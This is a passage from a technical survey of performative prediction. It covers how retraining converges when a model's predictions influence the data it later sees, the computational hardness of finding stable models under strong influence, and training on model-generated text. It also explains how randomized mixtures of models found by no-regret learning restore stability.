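where θ is the bank's weights on those features. Here ε measures how cheap gaming is, and it is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. Gaming changed only the features and had no effect on who defaulted. The applicants started again from their original features in every round.

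The simulation set ε to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. RRM converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, both open to gaming, RRM converged at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100.

Only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. The strong convexity came from a small penalty on large weights, which gave γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, while β was at least 2. The condition therefore required ε to be below about 0.027, but retraining also converged at values of ε far above that limit. This γ counts only the penalty's curvature, which probably explains part of the gap. The logistic loss adds its own curvature wherever the features vary, and this also limits how far the best model moves when the data change.

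A ratio below 1 reliably indicates that retraining will settle, but a ratio above 1 is only weak evidence that it won't. The simulation cannot show how real loan applicants behave, because the researchers wrote the formula for how the simulated applicants respond.

### Smaller steps

RRM replaces the deployed model outright in each round. An operator can instead adjust it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current data, and then redeploy it:

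θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

This is repeated gradient descent with step size η. For the coin with η = 0.1, the first three steps from zero reach 0.030, 0.056 and 0.078. Each step removes 14% of the remaining distance to the stable value, compared with 70% for full retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues were able to prove convergence for this method only under a stricter condition than ρ < 1. None of the four values of ε in their simulation met that condition, but the method still converged for the small ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then proved that the method converges with a small enough constant step size whenever ρ < 1, as long as the stable model is not on the boundary of the set of candidates. They also proved that for any ρ of 1 or more, there are problems where no choice of step sizes makes the method converge.

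Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain intuitively why weak influence is enough. Suppose the current model is a distance d from the stable one. If the data came from the stable model, the gradient would push the current model back with strength at least γd. The data actually come from the current model, which distorts the gradient by at most εβd. ρ is the ratio of this distortion to the push. For the coin, the push is 2d and the distortion is 0.6d. When ρ is below 1, the step still goes toward the stable model, and the distortion fades as the current model gets closer to it. They show that many standard training algorithms therefore find the stable model almost as efficiently as if its data had been available from the start.

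The ratio is the same whether the response is self-defeating or self-fulfilling, but the difference matters a great deal when steps are small. In the flood example, the share of flooded towns falls by five points for every one-point rise in the forecast, so ρ is 5. If the forecaster moves only a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome each time, the forecasts still approach the self-consistent value of 5/12 from any starting point. The navigation service can approach its even split in the same way. In both cases full retraining fails because it overshoots, and smaller steps prevent that. Smaller steps don't help when the outcome is 1 + 2θ, because any step toward the latest outcome moves the forecast away from the stable point.

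### Limited data and costly deployments

Real operators see a sample of the data and not the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues proved that RRM still gets within a distance δ of the stable model, with high probability, if ρ is below one half and each round's sample is large enough. The sample size in their theorem grows as

1/(εδ)ᵐ,

where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. With 10 features and one outcome, m is 11. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this comes to 10²², before constants. The proof requires the sample to resemble the full distribution in earth mover's distance, which takes enormous amounts of data when there are many features.

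Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this requirement by analyzing stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each data point. Their running example is a service that predicts how long a trip will take. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes and rain adds 12, but each minute the service adds to its usual 30-minute forecast keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. The stable forecast on rainy days is then 38 minutes rather than 42.

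The service could deploy an updated model after every trip, a method called *greedy deploy*. It could also make many updates under one deployed model before releasing the next, a method called *lazy deploy*. Both methods provably converge when ρ is below 1. After k deployments, greedy deploy's error bound is proportional to 1/k, the same rate as for ordinary training on data that the model does not influence.

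Lazy deploy can make the bound fall as 1/k² or faster, but this requires more data. For 1/k², the number of data points collected per deployment has to grow roughly as k to the power 2.2, so the tenth deployment needs about 160 times as many as the first. In experiments, greedy deploy generally did better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deploy did better when it was strong.

For a bank or a hospital, a new deployment usually costs far more than another data point. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao modified the standard algorithms so that the number of deployments grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, which means each tenfold gain in accuracy takes about the same number of additional deployments. Greater accuracy still requires more data, about as much as with the standard algorithms.

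### Reusing data from earlier rounds

RRM discards all data except the latest round's, which seems wasteful. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examines how much faster retraining could converge if it kept the earlier data. The paper first proves that plain RRM cannot have a better general rate than ρᵗ under the original assumptions. The coin example already illustrates this, since its distance shrinks by a factor of exactly ρ each round.

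They then considered every method that trains on a weighted combination of the data from past rounds. These methods have the same stable models as before but may reach them sooner. For some problems that meet the original assumptions, however, no such method can shrink the distance to the stable model by a factor better than ρ/2 per round on average. In the problem they constructed, each round reveals one new dimension of the stable model, and no mixture of old data contains information about later ones.

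Reusing old data can also make retraining converge where it otherwise might not. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel developed a related theory that measures a model's influence through its predictions rather than its parameters. Khorsandi and colleagues used a version of that theory with a slightly stronger assumption about sensitivity. They proved that averaging the last two rounds of data extends the convergence guarantee from ratios below 1 to ratios below about 1.155.

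They also tested the idea on credit data, in a simulation where applicants likely to be rejected by the model drew new values for some of their features. They measured how much a model's loss changed once people had responded to it. Using two rounds of data instead of only the latest nearly halved this change in the early rounds. Using more rounds helped further, but by less and less, while computing time and memory kept growing.

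Averaging can slow convergence. With the biased coin, every round approaches the stable value from the same side, so including older data slows the approach. If the forecaster averages the last two rounds, the third retraining gives 0.198, while plain RRM gives 0.2085. Averaging is most useful when retraining overshoots. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ and the loss is squared error, plain RRM swings ever more widely around the stable point of 0.4, but averaging the last two rounds makes it converge.

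### Populations that respond slowly

All these results assume that the public responds fully to each model before the next round of data collection. But borrowers may take years to change their habits, and what they do this year depends partly on the models they faced before. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj studied this case in 2022. As Khorsandi and colleagues summarize the work, each new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the population's previous state, through a fixed rule unknown to the operator. If this rule satisfies a condition similar to ε-sensitivity, RRM converges to an equilibrium in which the model is the best one for the distribution and the distribution no longer changes while that model is in use.

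Retraining converges more slowly if the coin responds gradually to forecasts. Suppose the probability of heads starts at 50% and each round closes only half the gap to the value that the current forecast would eventually produce. Retraining from a forecast of 0.5 then gives 0.575, 0.624 and 0.655. The forecasts still approach 0.714, but each round leaves 65% of the remaining distance, compared with 30% when the coin responds fully each round. A gradual response would help in the flood example. If the towns closed only a tenth of the gap each round, retraining would settle at 5/12, just as it does when the forecaster takes small steps.

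When the public responds slowly, an operator can also mistake an unfinished process for a stable one. Right after a deployment, the data still reflect the previous model. The new model was the best fit to such data, so the operator will find no better model by checking against current data, even if the public is about to respond strongly. The check shows whether the process is stable only after the data stop changing.

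An operator who knows something about how the population changes can use that knowledge instead of waiting. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents an algorithm that predicts how each decision will move a changing population. The algorithm is designed to find the best long-run result rather than a stable one, and it requires an estimate of how sensitive the population is to the decisions.

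The stable model may also move for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, such as a recession that changes how borrowers behave. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes greedy and lazy deploy in this case. Its bounds on the accumulated error, or regret, include the total distance the stable model has moved. If these movements die out quickly enough, the average error per round still goes to zero. If the stable model keeps moving by similar amounts, the bounds no longer guarantee this, however weak the model's own influence is.

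## Strong influence, neural networks and language models

The guarantee that retraining converges requires an influence ratio ρ below 1 and a loss that is convex in the model's parameters. Neural networks violate the convexity condition, and a widely used model may well have too much influence. When there is only one forecast to make and the response is continuous, repeatedly halving the range finds a self-consistent forecast even if influence is strong. The forecaster publishes 0.5, sees whether the outcome is higher or lower, keeps the half that must contain a self-consistent forecast, and repeats. Twenty halvings locate the forecast to within a millionth, even in the flood example, where ρ is 5. With many parameters, one deployment no longer rules out half of the candidates, and the search can become intractable.

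### The search for a stable model past ρ = 1

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that this happens almost as soon as ρ passes 1. The proof links stable models to Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, possibly randomized, and no player would gain by changing only their own. John Nash used the fixed-point theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but those theorems give no quick way to find it.

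Finding an approximately stable model belongs to a class of problems called PPAD. Roughly, each problem in the class gives the start of a path through an enormous network. Each step is easy to compute and a solution lies at the end, but the path may be exponentially long. Finding a stable model approximately is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium, which means that a fast method for either would solve every problem in the class quickly. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

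The proof turns any fixed-point problem into a search for a stable model. Let x be the model's parameters, and suppose that deploying x produces the outcome z = g(x), a list of numbers as long as x. The loss is

½‖x‖² − xᵀz.

This loss differs from the squared error ½‖x − z‖² only by a term that does not involve x, so the best model for the outcome z is x = z. Retraining therefore turns x into g(x), and x is stable exactly when g(x) = x. Both β and γ are 1, so ρ is the sensitivity of g.

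Now take any map T whose fixed point is hard to find, and let the outcome be

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

for some small λ. The maps g and T have the same fixed points. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most K, then g stretches them by at most 1 + λK, so a small λ brings ρ as close to 1 as desired. The cost is precision, because g moves each model only λ times as far as T does. With λ = 0.01, a model that retraining moves by just 0.001 is one that T moves by 0.1. The closer ρ is to 1, the more precisely one must find the stable model before the problem becomes hard.

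The table gives the resulting limits. The tolerance τ is the largest improvement available from moving to any other permitted model, as estimated from the slope of the loss at the current model.

| Influence ratio ρ | Finding a model that is stable to within τ |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, but the number of rounds grows as 1/(1 − ρ) |
| Exactly 1 | Retraining can cycle; a modified version needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/τ |
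| Up to 1 plus a multiple of τ⁴ | Time polynomial in the number of parameters and log(1/τ) |
| Up to 1 plus a multiple of τ | Time polynomial in 1/τ |
| 1 + τ/0.0147 | PPAD-hard in general |

For a tolerance of 0.001, the hard cases therefore start at or before ρ = 1.07. They involve only squared error, an affine (straight-line) response and parameters confined to the range from 0 to 1. Without that confinement, finding a stable model for an affine response means solving a system of linear equations, which is easy.

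The modified version of retraining in the table is Halpern iteration, which averages each retrained model with the starting one and gives the starting model less weight every round. If f(p) = 1 − p, plain retraining from 0 alternates between 1 and 0, while Halpern iteration gives 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on, approaching 0.5. The method for ratios up to about 1 + τ⁴ uses the ellipsoid algorithm, which repeatedly cuts away part of the space of candidates. This limit is barely above 1, since τ⁴ is a hundred-millionth when the tolerance τ is 0.01.

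These methods assume that the operator sees the exact result of each retraining. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that works from samples for any ρ up to and including 1 and does not slow down as ρ approaches 1. It averages the parameters of a stable mixture, a set of models from which the operator draws at random. For convex losses, such mixtures avoid the hardness for any ρ.

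PPAD-hardness would mean little if someone found a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, but Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a limit that would still hold. Suppose an operator can deploy any model and learn exactly what retraining on its data would produce. Any method that works for every response needs a number of such deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if moderate precision is enough and ρ is not far above 1. If the operator knows that the response is affine and the model has d parameters, d + 1 well-chosen deployments are enough to determine the response completely, and only the calculation remains hard.

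The worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works for every possible response, but finding a stable model may be easy for the response a particular bank faces. For example, nobody has settled how hard it is to find one when loan applicants adjust their features to game a classifier. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this may be easier than the general problem. They proved hardness only for a variant in which the institution also sets the cost of gaming, for instance through audits.

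### What a heavier penalty costs

An operator can always bring ρ below 1 by penalizing large parameters. A penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² adds α to the strong convexity γ and leaves the gradient's response to the data unchanged, so ρ falls from εβ/γ to εβ/(γ + α). But the penalty also moves the stable point, as it did for the navigation service. A large enough penalty keeps the stable model's parameters close to zero almost regardless of the data, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

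Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about penalties and works out their effect exactly in a simple case. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Suppose the average watch time is q + bf, where q is the video's intrinsic appeal, f is the prediction and b is the strength of the platform's influence. If the platform minimizes squared error plus a penalty of cf², each retraining replaces f with

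(q + bf)/(1 + c).

This converges whenever b lies between −(1 + c) and 1 + c, and the limit is q/(1 + c − b).

If b = 2, each predicted minute adds two real ones, and without a penalty the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of c = 4, the predictions for two videos whose intrinsic appeal is worth 3 and 6 minutes settle at 1 and 2 minutes, and people watch the videos for 5 and 10. Every prediction is too low by a factor of 1 + c, but the videos are in the right order. Hardt therefore argues that retraining recovers the ranking by intrinsic appeal but not the numbers.

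Two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate b and, from it, the stable predictions for the loss without a penalty. In this example, those predictions are −3 and −6 minutes, which are impossible as watch times and also in the wrong order. When influence is strong, then, the stable point for the loss without a penalty may not be worth finding.

The ranking stays the same only if promotion affects every video equally. If b is 4 for the less appealing video and 2 for the other, their predictions settle at 3 and 2 minutes, so the less appealing video ranks first. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences and show that the stable predictions need not be proportional to appeal.

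Hardt also considers a platform that uses only relative scores and rescales them after each retraining. The scores then converge to the direction of the intrinsic signal no matter how strong the influence is, as long as it is positive. If display accounts for 90% of the clicks and quality for 10%, scores that start at a right angle to quality come within one degree of it after about 45 rounds of retraining.

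In Hardt's model, influence is proportional to the score, so an item with a slightly higher score gets slightly more exposure, and a weak signal of quality can overcome strong influence. Search rankings may behave differently, because first place brings a large bonus however narrow the lead. If this bonus exceeds the difference in quality between two results, whichever result starts on top gets more clicks and stays there, which fits the browser-extension experiment.

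### Stability for neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every prediction unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks generally gives a different and worse network. Distance between weights is also a poor measure of influence, because the original and swapped networks may have very different weights, yet people see identical predictions and have no reason to react differently.

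Mofakhami and colleagues therefore made the data depend on the network's predictions. For two networks with prediction functions f and f′, let ‖f − f′‖² be the average squared difference between their predictions in the original population. As a function of the prediction, the loss must be γ-strongly convex and have a slope of at most M. Squared error meets both conditions when predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

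The condition on the response is stricter than before:

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².

The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence, the integral of (p′ − p)²/p, where p and p′ are the probability densities of the data under f and f′. It compares how common each kind of case is under the two networks, whereas earth mover's distance measures how far cases have moved. If every applicant adds one dollar to their reported income, the earth mover's distance is tiny, but the divergence is infinite when nobody reported those exact figures before. Mofakhami and colleagues could not use the weaker earth mover's distance because they found an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever, however small the sensitivity measured in that distance.

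Their last assumption keeps deployment from hiding the cases on which two networks disagree. It is enough that no kind of case becomes more than C times rarer. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between two networks' predictions by at most

√(Cε) · M/γ.

If this number is below 1, the predictions converge to a unique stable solution by the same contraction argument as before, though more than one set of weights may produce those predictions.

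This version of the theorem requires that the average of any two available prediction functions is also available, which is not generally true for a network of fixed size. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues proved a weaker result for squared error. If the ratio is below one half, retraining brings the predictions close to the stable ones, and how close depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor. This result covers networks of any size, but it assumes that each retraining finds the best possible weights, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

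An experiment tested the theory on credit data with a network that had six hidden units, and so fewer than a hundred weights. A simulated applicant with predicted default risk f was rejected with probability f + δ, and rejected applicants took new values for the features that people can easily change. The predictions ranged from 0 to 1 − δ. The ratio is then (1 − δ)/δ, so the result for real networks applies when δ is above about 0.67. Retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, including with hidden layers of up to 32 units.

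In these cases, the model's predictions have little influence. With δ = 0.7, even the safest applicant faces a 70% chance of rejection, and the prediction can only raise that to 100%. The experiment also made the chance of rejection rise smoothly with the prediction. A bank that rejects everyone above a cut-off would reintroduce the jump that the theorem excludes. Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that people often react to decisions based on predictions, and leave that case for future work.

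### A weaker notion of stability

Without such assumptions, theorists have settled for less. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, call a model stationary performative stable if the average gradient of its loss is zero on the data that it produces:

E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] = 0, with z drawn from D(θ).

Gradient training on those data would then, on average, leave the model unchanged. For a convex loss this is the same as ordinary stability, but for other losses it is much weaker, because a very different model might do far better on the same data.

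The earlier example of Holmes choosing a point on a line shows how weak the first-order test can be. Let Holmes's loss be 1 − (θ − z)² when he is at θ and Moriarty is at z. Its gradient in θ, −2(θ − z), is zero wherever Holmes goes, because Moriarty always goes to the same point. Every point therefore passes the test, although each is the worst reply to Moriarty's position. Farina and Perdomo proved that every mixture in this example has a stability gap of at least 1/4, so randomizing does not help.

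Li and Wai proved that greedy deploy approaches a point of this kind, but some average gradient remains. This bias is proportional to the noise in the gradients and to the sensitivity of the data, and lazy deploy reduces it. The result applies to a large network if its loss is smooth and the data respond smoothly, but it does not guarantee that the network is the best one for its own data.

### Models trained on their own output

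A model can also influence its future data by producing some of it. If people post machine-written captions or articles online, the next model may train on them. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied this case with m new human-labeled examples and k model-labeled ones in each round. The kinds of images and prompts stayed the same, so the model influenced only the labels.

Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A classifier that always gives the most likely label will label them all nurses. If such a model labels 80% of the new pictures, the share of nurses in the data approaches 93%. A model that draws its labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at two-thirds.

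The difference arises because a model that always picks the most likely label changes its answer for every ambiguous picture when the share of nurses moves from 49% to 51%. Sampling the labels instead makes the next dataset depend continuously on the current one, and the same shift changes only 2% of the labels.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a bound on how far a bias can grow. If a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total increase is at most

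δ(m + k)/m.

The multiplier is 2 when models label half of the new data and 5 when they label 80%. The theorem holds for models of any size that meet the condition, but whether a given model meets it has to be tested by experiment.

An image classifier's bias barely grew. Dogs made up half of its data, and after 90 rounds with 80% model-labeled data, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing. Bias grew more in a model that labeled people's activities and gender. In images of activities where about 70% of the people were women, it labeled 90% as women at the start and 97% within 16 rounds.

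For text, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to complete sentences. The model wrote 80% of the new completions. They counted quotation marks as a simple measure of repetitive text. When the model sampled from its more likely next words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it used beam search, which looks for the single most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. The bound relied on an estimate of δ from the first model, and no theorem guarantees that a language model using beam search stays within the bound.

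Deliberately overfitting the model lowered the final beam-search figure to 0.8, because an overfitted model behaves more as if it were sampling from its training data. But its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts unseen text, rose from 32 to 599.

Hardt proved a cleaner result for language models that learn to imitate text. Let P* be the distribution of human text, Pₜ the model's distribution in round t, and s the share of model-written text in the next training set. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next model simply matches the mixture:

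Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)P* + sPₜ.

When a share s of the data is model-written, each round multiplies the distance to human text by s. Even at 90% model-written data, the distance halves in about seven rounds. The share s acts like an influence ratio that can never exceed 1, so this is not strong influence in the earlier sense, even when most of the data is model-written.

Keeping old data slows the process. If each round adds new text to a permanent pool and a tenth of the additions are human, the distance shrinks only as t to the power −0.1, where t is the number of rounds. Halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If the initial pool is all human text, the distance starts at zero and the model stays correct.

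That last conclusion shows how idealized the theorem is. As Hardt notes, several papers from 2024 found that repeated training on generated text can make a model's output less varied or degrade it in other ways, which is often called model collapse. Limited data can cause this. For example, a word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 words, and a model that matches this sample exactly will never produce the word again. Other work from that year found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize training, which agrees qualitatively with Hardt's theorem. But for a real language model, with finite data and an imperfect fit, the theorem is only an analogy. The theorem also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which trains models on rewards instead of having them imitate text.

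The theorem treats human writing as fixed, though people may pick up phrases from the models they use. If human text moves a fraction c of the way toward the model's, the model's effective share of the data rises from s to s + (1 − s)c. For example, if the model wrote half of the data and c = 0.4, its effective share is 70%. Retraining would still converge to the original human distribution, but more slowly, as long as writers copy in fixed proportion and c stays below 1. If they copy a phrase only once it is common enough, their response may have a threshold, and this argument no longer applies.

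## How randomizing over models restores stability

In the warning example, officials act only when the forecast of a disaster exceeds 0.4, and any fixed forecast turns out wrong. But a forecaster who chooses at random between two forecasts can get arbitrarily close to stability. Farina and Perdomo proved in February 2026 that a similar approach works for every response, however abrupt, as long as the loss is bounded and convex.

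A stable mixture is a probability distribution over models such that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. The order of events matters. The operator draws a model from the mixture and deploys it. People react to the model drawn, not to the mixture. After many draws, the operator pools all the data and compares the mixture's average loss with that of the best single alternative. For a mixture μ, the stability gap is

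Gap(μ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)] − min over θ′ of E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with θ drawn from μ and z from D(θ).

Both averages use the same data. If μ puts all its weight on one model, the gap is that model's ordinary stability gap, so the definition for mixtures extends the earlier one. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a school department that draws a model for each student and bases the student's treatment on that model's score. The department has no reason to retrain if no other model would have predicted better across all students.

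Randomizing usually works in games because the opponent can't see the draw. If Holmes tosses a coin to choose his station, Moriarty has to guess which one. Here, people see which model was drawn and respond fully to it. Randomizing still helps because the alternative model θ′ can't change with the draw, so it has to do well on the data pooled from all the draws.

### Two forecasts for one warning

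Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.4 with probability 0.4 and 0.41 with probability 0.6. After a forecast of 0.4, the officials do nothing, the disaster happens, and the squared error is 0.36. After a forecast of 0.41, they act, the disaster does not happen, and the squared error is 0.1681. The average squared error is 0.24486.

In the pooled data the disaster happens 40% of the time. The best single forecast for those data is 0.4, with an average squared error of 0.24. The stability gap is therefore about 0.005. If the higher forecast is 0.4 + a, the gap is

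0.48a + 0.6a²,

which the forecaster can make as small as desired by moving the two forecasts closer together.

The response curve in this example drops from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 0.4 without passing through 0.4, so it never meets the diagonal. Mixing solves this problem because the forecaster can give the pooled data any disaster rate between 0 and 1 by changing the weights. The right weights make the disaster rate equal to the officials' threshold of 0.4. If the forecaster publishes the lower number with probability q, and both numbers are very close to 0.4, the gap is close to (q − 0.4)². An even split therefore leaves a gap of about 0.01 however close the two forecasts are.

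This would fail if the officials reacted to the mixture's average forecast. That average is 0.406, so they would act every time. The disaster would never happen, and a forecast of 0 would have been perfect.

The mixture is nearly stable, but it is a poor policy. Always publishing 0.41 would prevent every disaster, whereas under the mixture 40% of them still happen. The mixture also leaves towns unprotected at random, since two towns in identical danger may receive forecasts on opposite sides of the threshold.

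### Retraining on all past data

A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can still find such a mixture with a small change to ordinary retraining. Repeated risk minimization uses only the latest data, so in the warning example its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. Drawing at random from these forecasts does not help, because each has a squared error of 1, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had a squared error of 0.25 on the same data, a gap of 0.75.

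Suppose the forecaster instead fits each new forecast to all past outcomes. For squared error, the best fit is the share of past rounds in which the disaster happened. Starting from 0, the forecasts are

0, 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429, 0.375, 0.444, 0.4, …

When the disaster rate so far is above 0.4, the officials act and the rate falls; otherwise, they do nothing and it rises. The forecasts therefore converge to 0.4, with about two-fifths of them at or below it and the rest above. The table gives the stability gap of a mixture that draws each past forecast with equal probability.

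| Rounds of retraining | Gap when fitting the latest data | Gap when fitting all past data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

The latest forecast is still unstable on its own. After 1,000 rounds the next forecast is 0.4, and if the forecaster kept publishing it, the disaster would happen every time. Only the mixture is nearly stable, so the operator has to keep the old models and continue drawing from them at random.

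Farina and Perdomo work through the same example with the threshold at 0.5. The forecasts gather at 0.5, which is also the optimal forecast, so the mixture is optimal as well as stable. It is optimal only because the threshold is 0.5. With the threshold at 0.4, the mixture's squared error approaches 0.24, while a forecast just above 0.4 has an error of about 0.16.

### From low regret to a small stability gap

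Fitting each model to all past data is a simple example of no-regret learning, a branch of machine learning that makes no assumptions about where data come from. In each round, the learner picks a model θₜ, and an opponent who has seen it then picks the loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

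A population that reacts to a model is a special case of such an opponent. It sees θₜ and responds with a data point zₜ drawn from D(θₜ), which determines the loss ℓ(zₜ; θ) of every candidate. Farina and Perdomo's main theorem states that if an operator runs a no-regret algorithm on these losses and then draws uniformly from the models θ₁, …, θ_T, the stability gap of the mixture is at most

Regret/T.

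The proof is short. Take any alternative θ′ that does not depend on the data. Its expected advantage over the mixture is

(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

The operator cannot observe these expectations, only the one data point zₜ from each round. The observed advantage is

(1/T) Σ [ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′)],

and this is at most Regret/T by the definition of regret. What remains is to show that the two averages agree in expectation.

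The algorithm uses no randomness, so past data determine the model θₜ. Given those data, zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so the observed advantage in round t has an expected error of zero. The running total of these errors is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which have an expected value of zero even if the gambler chooses each bet based on earlier results. Similarly, each model can depend on earlier draws without biasing the comparison.

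The proof never compares D(θ) with the data from another model, so it holds even if the population responds in completely different ways to two nearly identical models. It requires a convex loss only because the known algorithms that achieve low regret against an opponent who sees the model rely on convexity.

The Regret/T bound holds only on average over all the data that might have arisen, and only against an alternative fixed in advance. Farina and Perdomo also prove a version that holds with high probability against every alternative at once, including one picked after looking at the data. That version adds a term that shrinks only as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, and grows with the number of parameters. It is an open question whether the faster rates below also hold with high probability.

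### How many rounds it takes

Existing bounds from no-regret learning apply directly. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss, W the width of the set of candidate models, and d the number of parameters.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the stability gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent with shrinking steps | 3MW/(2√T) |
| γ-strongly convex | Retraining on all past data, or gradient descent with faster-shrinking steps | M²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
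| Squared or logistic loss of a linear model | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Proportional to d·(log T)/T |

For a single forecast between 0 and 1 and squared error, M is 2, W is 1 and γ is 2. The general convex bound then guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 90,000 rounds, and the strongly convex bound guarantees it after about 770. In the warning example, retraining on all past data reaches that gap in fewer than 300 rounds.

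The last row covers the two most common losses in applied statistics. The squared error of a linear model, (y − θᵀx)², is not strongly convex for a single data point, because changes in θ that leave θᵀx the same do not change the loss. The earlier convergence theorems therefore covered these losses only with an added penalty on large parameters. Farina and Perdomo do not need this penalty, which would move the stable point.

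Perdomo proved an earlier version of this theorem in 2025 using methods from calibration. It covered yes-or-no outcomes under squared error and assumed that forecasts influence outcomes but not features. The newer theorem allows a model to influence both outcomes and features. Mixtures also avoid the PPAD-hardness that Anagnostides and colleagues found under strong influence, because that result applies to finding a single stable model.

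### Several forecasters and slow populations

Commuting times depend on the advice of several navigation services at once. An earlier theory of this case, by Narang and colleagues, required the influence ratios ρ₁, …, ρₙ of the n services to satisfy

√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

With 100 equally influential services, each would need a ratio below 0.1. Farina and Perdomo do not need this condition. If every service runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the record of the models they all deployed each day is a stable mixture for each service.

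However, the mixture is over whole days, so to reproduce it, the services would all have to draw the same past day and redeploy what each used that day. If they drew days separately, they would create combinations that never occurred, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The same argument extends to populations that respond slowly, where the data in round t can depend in any way on every model deployed so far. For example, borrowers' habits may reflect years of credit scoring. A no-regret algorithm still ensures that, on average, no fixed model would have done much better on the data that actually arose. This guarantee is weaker than a stable mixture, because an old model, if redeployed, would face a population with a different history. It also doesn't require the population to settle down, so an operator can have almost no regret while borrowers' behavior keeps shifting.

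### Why a stable mixture has to exist

In a second paper, from September 2026, Farina and Perdomo gave a proof that involves no learning at all. Imagine a game in which an operator chooses a mixture μ and a critic chooses an alternative model θ′. The critic's payoff is the amount by which θ′ would have beaten the mixture on the mixture's own data:

Φ(μ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ) − ℓ(z; θ′)], with θ drawn from μ and z from D(θ).

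If the critic moves first and picks θ′, the operator can simply deploy θ′ too, which makes the payoff zero. Stability is a stronger requirement because the operator must commit to a mixture before the critic picks the best alternative to it.

The minimax theorem says that under certain conditions the order of moves does not affect the value of a game. The stability proof uses Maurice Sion's generalization of John von Neumann's original theorem. Sion's version requires the set of models to be convex and compact, and the payoff to be linear in the operator's choice and concave and continuous in the critic's. The payoff is linear in μ because it is an average over draws from μ, and concave in θ′ because the loss is convex and enters with a minus sign. So the operator can also move first and hold the critic's payoff as close to zero as desired, using a mixture of finitely many models.

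This argument holds even if the distribution map jumps, because randomizing over models restores continuity. A small change in the mixture's weights always changes the pooled data only slightly, whereas an operator who must pick a single model can change the data completely by switching to a slightly different one.

### Finding a mixture with few deployments

No-regret learning deploys a new model in every round, and each deployment affects people. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In their September paper, they reduce the number of deployments by turning the minimax proof into an algorithm.

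With one parameter, the algorithm is essentially the halving search that finds a self-consistent forecast when the response is continuous. In the warning example, the forecaster first publishes 0.5. The disaster does not happen, so a lower forecast would have been better, and the forecaster rules out forecasts above 0.5. Publishing 0.25 leads to a disaster, so the forecaster rules out forecasts below 0.25. The next forecasts are 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.40625. Because the response in this example is discontinuous, the search closes in on the jump instead of a fixed point. After ten deployments, the forecaster has tried 0.3994 and 0.4004, which lie on either side of the jump. Publishing the lower one with probability 0.4 and the higher one with probability 0.6 gives a stability gap below 0.0005. Retraining on all past data would need about 7,500 rounds to make the gap that small.

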